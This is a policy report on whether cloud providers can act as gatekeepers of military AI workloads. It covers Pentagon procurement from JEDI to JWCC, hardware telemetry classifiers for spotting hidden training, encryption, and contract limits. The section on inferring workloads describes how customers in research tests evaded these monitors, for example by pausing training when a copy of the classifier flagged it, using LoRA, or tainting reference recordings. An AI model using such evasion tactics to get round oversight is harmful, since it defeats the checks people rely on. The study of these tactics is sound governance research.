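# Cloud providers as gatekeepers of military and other sensitive AI workloads

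## What a cloud provider does for a military, and what gatekeeping would require

A cloud provider rents out computing power, storage and software that run in its own data centres or on equipment it manages. The largest providers, known as hyperscalers, are chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now rent from the same companies as banks and retailers. In the United States, a federal policy called Cloud First encouraged agencies to stop maintaining their own servers, according to WTOP News' *The cloud revolution* (2026). Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* that the fighting after October 2023 strained the Israeli military's own computers and increased its reliance on outside suppliers.

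A cloud provider could in principle act as a gatekeeper by noticing that a customer was running something the company objected to or the law forbade, and refusing to run it. How realistic this is depends on what the provider does for the customer, which varies considerably with the type of service and where the machines are located.

### Renting at three levels

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard American definition, describes cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that a customer can obtain and release "with minimal management effort or service provider interaction". This matters for gatekeeping because a cloud is meant to let customers obtain resources without asking anyone at the company.

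Mell and Grance distinguish three service models. The table follows the division of work in the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) wrote for Pentagon programme managers who rent cloud services.

| Level | What the host looks after | What the customer looks after |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a service: bare servers, disks and networks | Physical machines, storage and cabling, and the software that divides one machine among several customers | Operating systems, applications, the virtual network, the data |
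| Platform as a service: a ready environment for building applications | All of the above, plus the operating system and the platform software | The applications it builds, the data |
| Software as a service: a finished application | Everything from the physical network up to the application | The data, user identities and whatever settings the application offers |

The division of responsibility between provider and customer varies by product, so DISA requires a written agreement that fixes it. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, a customer who rents a virtual server must patch its operating system and configure its firewall, while a customer who uses AWS's managed storage only stores and retrieves data, sets permissions and chooses encryption options. The more of the software a provider runs itself, the more it can tell about the kind of job the customer is doing. A company that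 rents out a bare server supplies the same thing whether the customer runs a payroll or a targeting model, but a company that runs its own speech software for the customer knows at least that the job is transcription.

Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model to get answers. The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (2025) describes how Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, trained a model to understand spoken Arabic using large volumes of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. Running a ready-made speech model over a recording is inference. Fine-tuning falls between the two, and Microsoft's *Azure Speech Speech to text* lets customers fine-tune the company's model on their own data. For a host, training and inference differ partly in timing, because a customer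 that has trained its own model can move it to other machines, but inference needs a machine every time somebody wants an answer.

### Where the machines stand

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, on a scale of Impact Levels (IL). DISA's guide lists four. IL2 covers unclassified information that needs no special control. IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, and IL5 the part of it that needs more protection, along with unclassified national security systems. IL6 covers classified information up to Secret. Missions above Secret fall outside the guide. For those the Pentagon uses the label IL7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". (Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, put the ceiling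 of both IL6 and IL7 at Secret, but that would leave IL7 with nothing to add.)

A region is a place where a provider clusters its data centres. Commercial regions serve the general public, and the Pentagon can use them for IL2 work. Government regions run much the same services but restrict who can use and administer them. AWS physically isolates its GovCloud regions from the rest of its network, checks at sign-up that each customer is an American entity, issues separate credentials and lets only vetted US citizens administer the machines. These regions hold data up to IL5. Customers with the right credentials can still reach them over the internet, and AWS still bills their use to an ordinary commercial account.

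Classified regions have no link to the public internet. Microsoft's have their own data centres, fibre and staff of US citizens, according to Redmond Magazine (2021). Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* describes direct connections to the government's classified networks. AWS opened its second region for Secret work in October 2025, with services authorised at IL6 (AWS, 2025).

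Both companies call these regions "air-gapped", though the provider's own staff may still run a classified region. An air-gapped installation on the customer's premises can be further removed from the provider. Google surveys the site, a hardware supplier ships the racks, and someone downloads the software elsewhere and carries it in on a portable drive. According to Google's documentation, the system never needs to contact Google because it has a local control plane, the software for creating, configuring, billing and shutting down rented resources. A production system needs as few as four racks. Either Google or a trusted partner may operate it, and the choice matters a great deal for gatekeeping because Google may have no staff on site if a partner runs the system.

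### One workload, from order to result

An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the military compiles intercepted calls, texts and audio messages on Azure, transcribes and translates them, and searches the text. Microsoft's public manuals for its commercial transcription service show how such a job would run on a large archive of recorded phone calls.

A military unit first opens an account, either itself or through a contractor, then picks a region and the services it wants. An American programme manager must choose an offering that the Pentagon has provisionally authorised, then get separate approval to operate the system built on it. The provider's control plane creates the resources and starts metering their use without any employee having to act.

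Next, a member of the unit follows Microsoft's *Locate audio files for batch transcription* to create a storage account, create a named container inside it, and upload the recordings. The cloud provider supplies and maintains the disks. The unit can also encrypt the files with its own keys, an option that DISA requires at every Impact Level.

At this point the cloud provider's speech software cannot read anything. The unit has to give the speech service an identity and grant that identity permission to read the container, and only someone with owner's rights over the storage can do so. In the strictest set-up that Microsoft describes, the storage account refuses all outside traffic and is used only to transcribe files already in it.

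The unit then submits the job as a short request that names the container and can select OpenAI's Whisper model instead of Microsoft's default. The host's software fetches the recordings and transcribes many of them at once on the host's processors. According to Microsoft's *Data and Privacy for Speech to text*, the service can also detect the language and mark which speaker said what, though it does not identify the speakers. The same document makes the customer responsible for obeying the law and for having permission to process the recordings.

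The service saves the transcripts to storage the customer has chosen, or to Microsoft's own if the customer hasn't chosen any, and the customer decides how long to keep them. Analysts then search the transcripts. The Israeli officer, for instance, used Azure to find conversations between two people in a 50-page document. Azure could also find passages where people gave each other directions, which the military could check against its own AI systems to pinpoint locations.

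The military makes that final check outside the rented service, in targeting systems it built itself. The host therefore runs the transcription and perhaps the search, and the customer alone decides what to do with the findings. The host's work can still affect targeting. Another intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues of targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew.

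The unit could also have done the same job with less involvement from the cloud provider. Microsoft sells its speech software in containers, packages that customers install on their own machines, so the audio never reaches the cloud service. Or the unit could have rented bare servers and installed its own speech model.

### Why outsiders see so little of it

Nothing about Microsoft's transcription service shows whether a customer is using it for military purposes. *Use cases for Speech to text* gives the example of a business that wants to learn from its call-centre recordings, and an intelligence unit orders the same service.

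Many of the orders are secret. In a 2024 report from Brown University, Gonzalez cited an estimate that US military and intelligence agencies awarded Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company at least $28 billion between 2018 and 2022. He thought the true value was probably much higher, because agencies classify many of the largest known contracts and keep them out of public procurement databases. Even announcements of deals can leave out basic details. When the Pentagon said in May 2026 that eight companies would put their AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks, Breaking Defense noted that it gave no start dates or dollar amounts. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, addressed what Congress and the public learn about how the military uses these tools.

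Much of what the military rents from cloud providers reaches it through resellers or through integrators, firms that hold the main contract and assemble systems from other companies' products. In 2019 the weapons maker General Dynamics won a $7.6 billion contract to supply the Pentagon with Microsoft's office software, Fortune reported. For *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Poulson (2020) searched four and a half years of public contract and subcontract records for such links. He found more than 5,000 federal subcontracts for Microsoft and several hundred each for Amazon and Google, with the military, police and border agencies among the buyers, according to Marketplace's *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar* (2020). Breaking Defense (2020) wrote that subcontracting creates "a false sense of distance" between a company's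 commercial and military business.

These numbers are old, but the practice continues. Carahsoft, a reseller, advertises all four grades of Azure, including Top Secret, on its sales page *Technical Comparison & Benefits*. NOTUS's *Billions In Taxpayer Dollars Set Aside For Small Businesses* found a civilian example, a Department of Labor agreement worth up to $35 million with a small firm that resells AWS, accompanied by the words "Only resale service required". AI models are also sold through intermediaries. Mednick and colleagues found that Israel's military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it had no partnership with that military.

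### Five conditions for leverage

A cloud provider that stops serving a customer ends its own part in the work, but it has leverage only if it can change what the customer does by withholding service or threatening to. To have that leverage, a provider must meet five conditions, which the later sections test.

1. The host must know of the use. Knowing that a customer transcribes a great deal of audio is a long way from knowing whose voices are on it. AWS has told its public-sector customers that it lacks "visibility into what customers are uploading". Staff may also guess more than anyone tells them. An intelligence source in +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* said that Microsoft's people were "not supposed to be told exactly what it is" but could easily work it out. Microsoft denies having known of any surveillance of civilians.

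2. It must have the right to refuse. Providers publish acceptable use policies, lists of uses that customers agree to avoid. A government may insist instead on a lawful-use clause, which lets it use the product for any lawful purpose whatever the supplier's own policies say. A host that cuts off a customer without a contractual right to do so risks breaking the contract.

3. It must have the technical means to stop the use. A company that runs the control plane in its own data centre is in a different position from one whose software went into a military building on a portable drive. Precision counts too. A host that can only shut off a whole defence ministry, hospitals and payroll included, will hesitate longer than one that can disable a single project.

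4. The customer must find the host hard to replace quickly. The test is how long a move would take, set against how urgently the customer needs the work done. The Pentagon treats easy replacement as a goal: the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, issued under the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, promises an architecture that prevents "AI vendor lock".

5. The host must be able to bear the customer's retaliation. A government can cancel a company's other contracts, shut it out of future ones or turn legal powers against it. After a dispute over safety restrictions on military use, Martin reported, the Pentagon labelled the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from work for the department and its contractors. Anthropic supplies models and is no hyperscaler, but a host that refuses a military customer has to reckon with the same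 kind of response, and often with a larger government business to lose.

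## How the Pentagon buys cloud computing, from JEDI to the successor of JWCC

A cloud provider's contracts with the government strongly affect how hard it is to replace and how much it would lose by angering the government. The CIA signed first, giving AWS a $600 million contract in 2013, called C2S, to supply commercial cloud services to all 18 American intelligence agencies, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). AWS opened its first region for Secret work in 2017. When the Pentagon sought a large cloud of its own in 2018, AWS was the obvious favourite.

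### JEDI: one contract, one winner

The Department of Defense wanted one company to run the main store of data for the military services worldwide, under a contract called the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Oracle and other technology companies formed a loose coalition to argue for splitting the work among several vendors. The department replied that, under acquisition law, awarding several contracts would be slow and could delay new tools for troops (Capaccio and Nix, *Winner Takes All*, 2019).

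Google withdrew from the JEDI competition in October 2018, some months after staff protests over another military AI project. It said it could not be sure that the work would fit its new AI principles, and that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract. The missing certifications make this a weaker example of principled refusal, since Google might not have won anyway. The withdrawal also had little effect on the Pentagon's procurement. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM stayed in the running, and the department kept its plan to choose a single winner.

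By April 2019 the department had also eliminated Oracle and IBM, saying that only Amazon and Microsoft met its minimum requirements. Few cloud companies could hold the military's secrets, and Capaccio and Nix attributed Amazon and Microsoft's lead partly to their higher-level security clearances.

Microsoft won the JEDI contract in October 2019, and AWS sued, alleging that the department had overlooked Microsoft's failures to meet the requirements because President Trump considered Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, a political enemy. The department denied this. In April 2020, its inspector general reported finding no evidence that Trump had swayed the award, but said that White House officials had limited the inquiry. Oracle had already sued, alleging that Amazon had offered jobs to two Pentagon employees working on the contract. An appeals court ruled against Oracle in September 2020 because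 the company would not have qualified for the contract regardless of the alleged conflicts.

The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021. John Sherman, its acting chief information officer, attributed the decision to "mission need" and said the prospect of endless litigation had not driven it (Nix and Capaccio, 2021, *Pentagon discards $10 billion cloud deal awarded to Microsoft*). His account is hard to accept in full, because officials had said earlier that year that they might scrap the contract if the court refused to dismiss Amazon's claims of political interference, and the court refused in April.

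Amazon's lawsuit had helped to stall the Pentagon's most prominent cloud purchase for well over a year. Any losing bidder can try to delay a contract by suing over who won it, but such a lawsuit gives the company no say over how the military uses the machines. The military still had cloud services during the delay. Nix and Capaccio noted that the department had more than a dozen other cloud projects, including some with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

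### JWCC: from ceiling to spending

The Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). When it cancelled JEDI, it thought that only Microsoft and Amazon could do the work, but in December 2022 it gave contracts to those two and to Google and Oracle, under a shared ceiling of $9 billion. *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle* (Copp and O'Brien, 2022) quotes an analyst who thought that having four suppliers could improve the department's bargaining position.

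The ceiling is the most the four companies together may receive, and the Pentagon committed none of it when it signed, according to RTTNews. JWCC is an "indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity" contract, which sets the terms on which military offices may buy. The offices then buy through task orders, each of which hires one company for a particular job.

A Navy office that wants to move a maintenance database to the cloud, for example, takes its needs to DISA, the agency that manages JWCC. DISA helps the office compare services and costs, and generates the procurement paperwork from approved templates. The office must then give all four companies a fair opportunity to compete for the order, unless it can justify an exception. The process takes 45 business days on average, according to *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military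 communications professionals.

The finished order has a lifecycle value, an estimate of everything the office may buy over the order's full term. The office then obligates, or legally commits, money to the order, usually in instalments. For example, the US Department of War (2026) announced an Air Force order outside JWCC for Microsoft software worth $1.44 billion through April 2029, and the Air Force obligated $209 million of that at the start.

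Published totals for JWCC differ widely because they measure different stages of this process. Jeff Marshall, who directs hosting at DISA, told the trade outlet MeriTalk in June 2026 that 205 task orders had a lifecycle value of just over $7.2 billion, or about $35 million each. MeriTalk also reported an earlier DISA count of $3.9 billion. Obligations are far lower, at about $1 billion by September 2026, with $564 million (55%) going to AWS and $291 million (28%) to Microsoft, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract*.

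A few weeks earlier, Defense One's *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*, using a different firm's data, reported $526.5 million for AWS, $221 million for Microsoft, $76.9 million for Oracle and $35.9 million for Google. AWS has more than half of the total in both counts. Most of the $7.2 billion is therefore business that the companies may get in later years, if the Pentagon keeps funding it.

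The sums are modest for a department of this size, but much of the work is sensitive. DISA's programme manager for JWCC told AFCEA that most of the work runs at IL5 and IL6.

### Competition before the order, dependence after it

Four companies can compete for a new workload, but once one of them has it, the others may no longer be realistic alternatives. Two disputes at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears challenges to federal contract awards, illustrate this with figures.

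Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, wanted to move its systems from a contractor-operated cloud environment to one that the Navy had designed and owned. It planned to "lift and shift" them, moving the software largely unchanged. In September 2025 DISA gave AWS a $75.7 million task order for part of the work without competition. According to GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026), the agency had concluded that only AWS could do the job without "significant redevelopment of existing systems". It estimated that using another provider would cost $75 million and cause a delay of at least 36 months.

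Four days later, DISA gave Microsoft a $64.6 million order for another part of the same command's systems, again without competition. This time DISA concluded that only Microsoft could do the work. According to GAO's companion ruling, also titled *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026), DISA estimated that choosing another provider would cost $80 million and, as with the earlier order, cause a delay of 36 months or more.

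In each case, leaving the provider would have cost about as much as the order itself, or more. JWCC's estimated completion date is June 2028, so a three-year switch that began in September 2025 would have outlasted the contract.

The estimates may be too high, since the agency produced them to justify skipping a competition and so had a reason to overestimate. Identical delays for two different sets of systems also suggest a rough guess. GAO did not test the estimates. The challenger, a small firm called G2 Ops, mainly argued that it should have received the work because the work involved technology it had developed. In the AWS case, GAO held that only a company with a JWCC contract could contest the decision to skip competition, and it decided the Microsoft case on other grounds. But even half the estimated delay would be a long time for a military customer whose provider had cut it off.

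The Microsoft dispute also suggests that cloud providers have a smaller power, which is to make business harder for the companies that resell their services. G2 Ops told GAO that Microsoft had refused to renew its licence to resell Azure despite several requests, but said it could get a licence through another reseller.

The Navy has since made it easier for offices with new projects to choose among providers, including Google and Oracle. Its central cloud office placed task orders with all four JWCC companies, according to DVIDS, the military's media service, so that Navy units can buy through existing orders. An office whose software depends on AWS still has to rewrite or adapt that software before switching to another provider.

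### The successor contracts

DISA is replacing JWCC with the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace, which will consist of two contracts. It requested bids for the first, called Core, on 8 September 2026, with a deadline of 6 October. Only US-based hyperscale providers may compete, MeriTalk reported. Core has a spending ceiling of $21.6 billion over a five-year base period and one five-year option. If the Pentagon spent the full amount evenly over ten years, the winners would share about $2.2 billion a year.

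Marshall projected in June that an award would come in the last quarter of fiscal 2027 (July to September 2027). As of early December 2026, no award or protest appears to have followed the bids.

Core is open to customers across the federal government, not just the Pentagon. One of the seven tasks in its work statement covers moving data and applications within and out of a provider's cloud in standardised formats, according to GovCon Wire's *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability UCM Core IDIQ*. Standard formats should make stored data easier to move, but they help less with an application that a military office has built around one company's own databases, security tools and AI services.

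The military also wants more of those services. In draft requirements published in May, DISA asked providers to offer AI at every classification level and help with labelling data and training and deploying models, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s JWCC follow-on would create cloud marketplace, expand AI and edge computing*. Each service an office adopts is another it would have to replace if it changed providers. DISA also asked for portable and vehicle-mounted equipment that keeps working over a weak or broken connection, which should make units in the field less vulnerable to any kind of interruption.

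The second contract, Premier, is for all other suppliers. One tier will cover finished software, platforms for building applications, and infrastructure from companies smaller than the hyperscalers. Another will admit start-ups and small businesses, which could join while they wait for security authorisation. DISA expects to issue the final request for bids in the first quarter of 2027 and to make awards in the third, Washington Technology reported. Premier will probably widen the choice of software more than the choice of hosts, because a small company that sells the Pentagon an application may itself rent servers from AWS or Microsoft.

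DISA also intends to manage established systems itself, though companies will still help with research and experiments. "We're not looking to hand over the keys to the kingdom anymore," Marshall told MeriTalk.

### Which side needs the other

JWCC contributes very little to the providers' cloud revenue. The table compares average yearly obligations under the contract since December 2022 with the cloud revenue each company reports. The obligation figures for AWS and Microsoft come from Washington Technology, and those for Oracle and Google come from Defense One.

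| Provider | JWCC obligations to date | Average per year | Annual cloud revenue | JWCC as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $564 million | about $150 million | $107.6 billion (2024) | 0.14% |
| Microsoft | $291 million | about $78 million | over $75 billion (Azure, year to June 2025) | 0.10% |
| Oracle | $77 million | about $21 million | about $24 billion (year to May 2025) | 0.09% |
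| Google | $36 million | about $10 million | $43.2 billion (2024) | 0.02% |

The companies define cloud revenue differently, so the last column is only a guide to scale. Their sales have also grown since those years, which makes the current shares smaller. Even if AWS held 55% of the $7.2 billion in lifecycle value and received all of it in a single year, the money would equal less than 4% of its 2024 sales. On these figures, any of the four could leave JWCC and lose only a small share of its revenue.

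But JWCC accounts for only part of the companies' sales to the government. The Air Force's $1.44 billion software order, which is not included in JWCC's totals, is worth almost five times all that the Pentagon had obligated to Microsoft under JWCC by September. The Air Force bought the software through Dell, also without competition. Bloomberg Government's *New Pentagon Cloud Program Will Eat Into Vendors’ Revenue* predicted that integrators and resellers would lose business to direct purchases under JWCC, but sales through them are still very large, at least for office software.

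Intelligence work adds an unknown amount. AWS holds a place on C2E, the intelligence agencies' later cloud contract, and won the National Security Agency's "Wild and Stormy" contract. Washington Technology describes these as multibillion-dollar awards, but agencies do not publish what they spend under them. The $28 billion estimate that Gonzalez cited works out at $5.6 billion a year for Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent together, while AWS alone had sales of about $80 billion in 2022. Even on that estimate, defence and intelligence work was valuable to the three companies, but none of them relied on it to survive.

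AWS nevertheless seems to want this customer badly. It plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity across its government, Secret and Top Secret regions. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian government, it is offering federal agencies discounts worth $1 billion through 2028. It then proposed a similar deal to the intelligence agencies and in 2026 announced up to $1 billion in credits for them through October 2030. Obligations of $150 million a year would not justify spending on that scale, so AWS must expect much more government work than JWCC has brought it.

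The credits can also make agencies more dependent on AWS. They reward agencies for moving workloads to its cloud, and an agency that accepts them may later face exit costs like those the Navy estimated. Those costs can help AWS keep the agency as a customer for many years.

Pentagon contracts also bring prestige. Daniel Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Copp and O'Brien that the department was "the best reference customer you could have", because other buyers take its choice as a sign that a provider can keep data safe. The smaller contenders may value that prestige most. Forrester's *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract* called the award a huge boon for Oracle, which trailed its three rivals by a wide margin, and a big win for Google.

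Google won a place on JWCC, JEDI's replacement, four years after withdrawing from JEDI, so the withdrawal did not shut it out of later Pentagon cloud work. It has so far received the smallest share of the money among the four providers, but the spending data don't show whether that is related to the withdrawal.

A cut-off would hurt the military first, because a provider can stop serving its systems much sooner than the military could rebuild them, which might take years. The provider would lose little if the Pentagon responded only by cancelling JWCC orders, but far more if the government also stopped buying its office software, barred it from intelligence work and left it stuck with billions of dollars' worth of specialised data centres. JWCC spending alone therefore understates both how much the Pentagon depends on its cloud providers and how much a provider could lose by defying it.

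### Hosting the companies that arm the military

In the summer of 2026 AWS extended its classified business to the Pentagon's suppliers. Companies that design weapons and other defence systems also work with classified data, and until then they generally had to build and maintain their own secure computer rooms to do so. AWS Secret Cloud for Industry lets contractors, research institutions and other organisations with the right clearances rent computing capacity from AWS instead. According to Amazon, the service has provisional authorisation at IL6 and runs in AWS's Secret-East region. Customers connect to it over private links from their existing secure sites.

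Northrop Grumman, which makes military aircraft and missile systems, was the first to use it. AWS says a contractor can get a new classified environment in days, whereas buying and installing hardware took months. AWS is also offering up to $20 million in credits to help contractors and research centres move.

Through the service, AWS hosts work that the Pentagon pays for but does not host itself. A missile designer's simulations may run on AWS even if the military office that ordered the missile has never placed a JWCC order, and the designer's payments to AWS will not appear in JWCC's totals. If AWS stopped serving such a contractor, the government's own cloud accounts would keep working, but the military's order could arrive late.

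The arrangement also gives the government power over AWS. DISA authorised the service to handle Secret data, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors' classified facilities, must approve each customer before it connects. AWS can therefore rent this capacity to private companies only while the Pentagon trusts it with classified work.

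## What a provider can see and switch off

Two of the five conditions for leverage, knowing how a customer uses the service and being able to stop that use, are largely technical. Whether a provider meets them depends mostly on where the machines are and who runs them.

### Records a host cannot avoid keeping

A cloud provider has to record who rented its machines and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what else providers hold, based on interviews with six commercial providers and on published privacy policies. Identity records include names, billing addresses, payment details, and sign-in times, devices and internet addresses. Customers can falsify much of this. If a military buys through a reseller, the billing name may be the reseller's.

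Billing records are much harder to falsify because the provider's own systems produce them. They cover the machines and services a customer used, the region, the hours, and the data moving in and out. In the transcription job described earlier, Microsoft could tell from these records how much audio an account submitted and how much storage it rented.

Providers also monitor the health of their equipment. They measure power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some record how heavily each AI chip is used and how fast it moves data to and from memory. They do not normally collect a customer's code, data or training settings, and generally design their services so that they cannot inspect this information.

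A provider can use billing records alone to estimate how much computing a customer could have done. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the time rented, and the share of top speed that real jobs reach. For example, 1,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 30 days at 40% of top speed, perform about 10²⁴ operations. This total is an upper limit for any single job, since the customer may have split the chips among several.

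Such a total helps identify very large training runs. An American executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the total in this example. A military unit could fine-tune a speech model or transcribe a large archive with far fewer operations.

### Inferring the kind of work

Training and inference put different demands on a chip. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the model processes some data. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's internal numbers should change, and then an update to those numbers. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same data. Each update can also briefly lower the chip's power draw. The largest training runs keep thousands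 of chips under a steady load, with heavy traffic among the machines and little to the outside world.

Researchers have used these differences to build classifiers, programs that guess the type of job from measurements of the hardware. Heim and colleagues described one that was 95% accurate at telling apart AI jobs of ten designs. They doubted it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine. They added that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

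In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had yet systematically tested such classifiers on customers who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in June, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran about 1,400 jobs on nine models of Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already supply, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling training from other work, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of everything else.

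Those error rates matter more when training is rare. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and the same rates apply. The classifier would catch 99 of the training jobs but also flag about 300 others, so about three out of four alarms would be false.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. In the last round, the evader could study how the classifier worked and, for example, run a copy of it alongside the job, pausing training whenever the copy's output pointed to training. The improved classifier caught 43% to 87% of training hidden by disguises from that round that were new to it. Training was hardest to detect when it was mixed with a lot of ordinary inference and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model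 unchanged. But the classifier caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several data-centre GPUs. A provider therefore has a good chance of noticing that a customer is building a large model, and a lower chance if the customer is only adapting a finished one.

These results assume that the customer cannot tamper with the readings. That is fair in the provider's own data centre, but a customer who controls all the software on the machine could report false values. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on AI models it had not seen before. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%.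 The classifier caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, and 48% to 88% under the fourth, which used LoRA. Adding a rule that looked for a dip in power raised detection of the LoRA disguise to at least 98%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that uses recordings of only the work an operator has declared and flags anything that looks different. In a test on one chip, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate, a thousand chips would produce more than a hundred false alarms an hour. An operator could also spoil the check by secretly training during the initial recording. In one test, adding about 90 seconds of training to less than half an hour of reference recordings made the monitor miss a hidden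 training run completely.

Both sensor studies used a single chip, and both methods need physical access to it. On a military base, the military would have to allow the sensor in. Kimpson's method would also require an intelligence agency to declare what it was running.

Customers can also split their work among accounts, providers and computing clusters. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists this as an unsolved problem for workload classification. One provider's records do not cover what a customer does with another provider or on the customer's own machines.

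The greatest limitation for military work is that none of these methods reveals a job's purpose. Rahman and Tajdari cite a more detailed tool, WAVE, which can tell families of inference jobs apart with 87% to 93% accuracy. But WAVE makes a job take at least 13 times as long, and it would not show what the customer wanted the results for either.

A provider may learn more from ordinary business information than from any classifier. In its 2025 inquiry into an Israeli intelligence unit, Microsoft relied on its own business records.

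### What encryption hides

Encryption at rest scrambles files on a disk so that someone who steals or copies the disk cannot read them. The provider usually manages the keys by default, so this protects the customer from thieves more than from the provider.

With customer-managed keys, the customer controls the key that unlocks the data. The storage system typically encrypts each file with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key. The master key can be stored in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without releasing it. When the speech service needs a recording, the storage system sends the encrypted data key to the module, which decrypts it only if the customer's settings permit it. The customer can make the whole archive unreadable, even to the provider, by withdrawing that permission.

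The speech service still has to decrypt a recording to transcribe it, so software that the provider wrote and operates has the plain audio in memory while the job runs. Customer-managed keys let the customer decide when that software can read the content, but they don't hide the content from it during the job. The provider can also see the number and size of the files, the times of access and often the file names. If the provider also runs the module that holds the keys, suspending the account could lock the customer out of its own data. Some customers avoid this by keeping the master key on their own equipment.

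Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts that area's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Before sending anything sensitive, the customer gets a signed statement from the chip identifying the software it has loaded. The customer releases the keys to the data only after checking the signature and the software. Nvidia's H100 and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel have this feature, according to Heim and colleagues, and cloud providers increasingly offer it.

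The protection is strongest when the customer brings its own software. If the protected area runs the provider's speech program, the customer has to make sure the program does not send the transcripts elsewhere.

Confidential computing also leaves a good deal exposed. The host still assigns the machine, bills for the hours, carries the network traffic and supplies the power. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals to recover the structure and internal numbers of AI models. Other researchers reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model handled each piece of it. Such attacks take skill and often physical access, which a host has. Encryption also doesn't prevent the host from turning the machine off.

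The same technology could in principle let a provider learn more. In 2024, Heim and colleagues suggested that a customer could use it to prove a single fact, such as having left a certain dataset out of training, without revealing anything else. Nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use at the time, and a military customer would have to agree to supply them.

### What the Pentagon lets a provider do with its records

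The Pentagon also restricts its providers by contract. Its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), include a standard clause for cloud services, *252.239-7010 Cloud Computing Services* (2023). Under this clause a provider may not "access, use, or disclose" government data unless the contract or order specifically authorises it.

The clause has a separate rule for "government-related data", meaning material that the provider creates or obtains by storing, processing or communicating the government's data. The provider may use such data only "to manage the operational environment that supports the Government data", unless a contracting officer approves another purpose in writing. Business records, such as financial and legal records, are exempt.

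An invoice showing that a Navy office rented 500 AI chips in March is probably a business record. A log of how hard those chips worked from second to second probably counts as government-related data, because it came from processing the Navy's data. If so, the provider could use the log to find a faulty machine, but would need written permission to run a classifier on it to check whether the Navy was breaking an acceptable use policy, even if the log could reveal a violation.

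These limits extend to subcontractors and continue after the contract ends. The provider must also tell the Pentagon promptly if anyone else, including another federal agency, requests the data. The Pentagon may inspect the provider's facilities and question its staff. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*, which replaced the surrounding rules from 1 February 2026, kept the limits on access unchanged. The clause applies to the Pentagon's contracts, and foreign militaries negotiate their own terms.

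### What a host can stop

A provider can suspend a whole account by disabling its credentials and shutting down its machines through the control plane. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible and note that the practice is already widespread. The provider doesn't need to know what the customer is running, but a suspension stops everything in the account.

A provider can also withdraw one service, such as storage or transcription, and leave the others working. It can do the same with an AI endpoint, the network address where a customer's software sends requests to a model that the provider runs. Once the provider blocks the customer's account there, the next request fails. Milder measures include slowing the customer's service or reducing the number of chips it may use.

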